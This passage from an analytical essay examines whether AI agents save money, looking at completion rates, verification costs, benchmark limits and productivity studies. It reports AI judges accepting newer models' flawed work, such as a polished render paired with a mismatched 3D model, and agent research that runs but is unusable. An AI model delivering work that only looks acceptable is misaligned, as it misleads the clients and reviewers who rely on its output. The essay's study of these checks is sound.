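An agent with a 15.8 percent completion rate may not save a client money. The client would have to review about six deliverables for each one worth accepting, and would pay for all six. The Center capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If the agent spent half of that on average, each accepted project would cost about $475 to produce, more than twice the median price.

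The index's own measure of savings, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when an agent does the ones it can complete for less than a freelancer. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose there are ten projects at $600 each, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt can complete one of them. The total cost falls from $6,000 to $5,450, so autoflation is 9.2 percent. A client who didn't know which project the agent could do would try it on all ten, spend $500 on attempts and $5,400 on freelancers, and save only 1.7 percent. If checking the deliverables cost more than $10 each, the client would lose money. Autoflation is therefore an upper limit on savings, and a client could approach it only by predicting which projects the agent can complete.

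It may be difficult to predict which projects an agent will complete. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates don't fall as projects take professionals longer, so a client can't simply give the agent the short ones. On GDPval and the office benchmark, models do worse on longer tasks, which is the more familiar pattern.

Both benchmarks also leave out work that is hard to turn into a self-contained task. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or communication with others. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not imply that agents could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

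*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the criteria, with an average score of 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, but it knows what it would accept from its own staff. Its results also show that a score of 65 percent can't stand in for q, because work that meets two thirds of an employer's requirements may still be unusable.

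### Programs in place of expert judges

Expert judgment is expensive, and models don't yet replace it well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the deliverables in real applications, and tuned it until it matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3 percent for four older models. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human reviewers, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent, but it still ranked the models almost correctly.

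A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 suggests why. The model delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the mismatch, the judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and agents are still bad at using 3D software. The Center's judge had the right error rate for the mistakes older models made, but the newer models made more convincing ones.

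Zhou and colleagues therefore argue for grading with programs, partly because changing a benchmark's LLM judge may make old and new scores incomparable. For their 100 office tasks, they wrote 219 checks that files open and are usable, and 2,009 checks of the files' content. A file that fails any usability check scores zero. They compared the programs' verdicts with those of experts, item by item, and revised the programs until the two mostly agreed.

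This method works well for tasks with concrete requirements, but Zhou and colleagues had to remove requirements that were too subjective to check reliably. A program can confirm that a presentation has ten slides and the right sales figures, but the score doesn't measure whether the presentation would persuade a customer, which may be why someone wanted it. The method would be hard to use for the Remote Labor Index, since many of its projects depend on how something looks or sounds.

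The office benchmark also shows how much the cost of checking depends on the size of the task. The researchers priced the average task at $6.86, based on 2.32 hours of junior office work in China. Qwen3.7-Plus cost $0.22 per task, about 3 percent as much. But if the person who receives the file earns $30 an hour, 14 minutes of checking costs about as much as the task itself. Even the best human submission scored zero on 29 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent for Qwen3.7-Plus, so a fair comparison would also count the time someone spends checking the junior worker.

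### What happened when people used the tools

Benchmarks estimate what would have happened without the agent, but an experiment can measure it by randomly assigning whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, drawn from projects the developers had contributed to for an average of five years.

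The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected to be 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so a tool without that knowledge was more likely to slow them down, and the result may not apply to people who are new to a project.

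It also applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster, though neither result clearly differed from zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. The estimate is about the same size as before, but the review apparently overlooks that a slowdown had become a speed-up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and so stayed out of the study or withheld those tasks. It calls its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

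A company doesn't necessarily get faster when individuals do, because somebody has to review their work. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. Both h and e in the formula had therefore risen. The data are observational, so other changes at the companies may have contributed.

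Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

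The seven hours are hard to interpret, because METR's developers misjudged even whether AI had saved them time, and Google sells the kind of tool the survey covers. The answers about backlogs seem more informative, because researchers can see whether ideas are piling up without imagining how long their week would have been without AI. A longer list of hypotheses has some value if it lets a laboratory choose better ones to test. But most of the value of a hypothesis comes after someone has tested it, and the survey suggests that testing hasn't kept up.

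In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Both attempts would have passed a check on whether the experiments ran, although q was zero. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents produce acceptable research. These researchers may also have favoured their own approach, though they were unusually well placed to see what was wrong. Most people who commission research don't have access to a reviewer who already knows the answer.

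### Does the cost of checking set the limit?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this problem. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep driving down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification comes to limit how much value the economy gets from agents. The two costs divide work into four zones:

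| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A patch with a thorough test suite belongs in the first zone. A long research report may belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, because an agent can write one for a few dollars while a careful reader needs days to check its argument.

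The GDPval figures fit the theory well. For GPT-4o, review made up about a fifth of the expected cost per task, and most of the rest went to people redoing the work. With a model whose work experts accept 83 percent of the time, review would make up nearly three fifths of a much smaller total. If expert review still cost $86 per task, even a free model that never failed could make these tasks only about 4.2 times cheaper. Likewise, in the example at the start of this section, making the agent free adds $5 to the net value, while halving the cost of checking adds $20.

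The Remote Labor Index fits less well. Its evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project that had taken a professional 28.9 hours. Even with three evaluators, judging took about 2 percent as long as the work, so the main limit was the agents' capability rather than the time needed for verification. Judging could take a client longer, because a client wouldn't have the professional's version for comparison, as the evaluators did, and a good design takes longer to approve than a corrupted file takes to reject. Mazeika and colleagues also expect evaluation to need more time and experience as the agents' work becomes more complex, so verification may become the limit later.

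The cost of checking also varies more than the theory suggests. A company that spends $4,000 on a test suite and uses it on 1,000 patches pays $4 per patch. The cost can also fall if reviewers check only a random sample of outputs or if agents write formal proofs. These methods work best for repeated tasks with clear requirements and help little with a one-off market analysis.

Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI, because models share blind spots and so create false confidence. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge supports the warning, since it more than doubled the newer models' acceptance rates. But it still did a good job of ranking them, so the warning applies more to deciding whether a piece of work is good enough than to choosing between two agents.

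Their most worrying claim is that companies will find it profitable to use unverified work, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the harm. The formula shows how this can happen. In the example, skipping the check saves $40 and an error costs $500. If everything else stays the same, a company that pays for its own errors gains from skipping the check only if the chance of a harmful error rises by less than 8 percentage points. If its customers bear half the cost, each error costs the company $250, and it gains from skipping the check if the increase is below 16 points. An increase between 8 and 16 points therefore makes skipping the check profitable for the company but harmful overall.

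Some companies skip checks. In Amplifying's sample of merged agent pull requests, 44.3 percent had no recorded review by anyone other than the author, and the Faros data show incidents per pull request rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also appear if companies mainly skipped reviews of small changes where an error would cost little. Telling the two explanations apart would require records of what the unreviewed changes did, what their errors cost and who paid.
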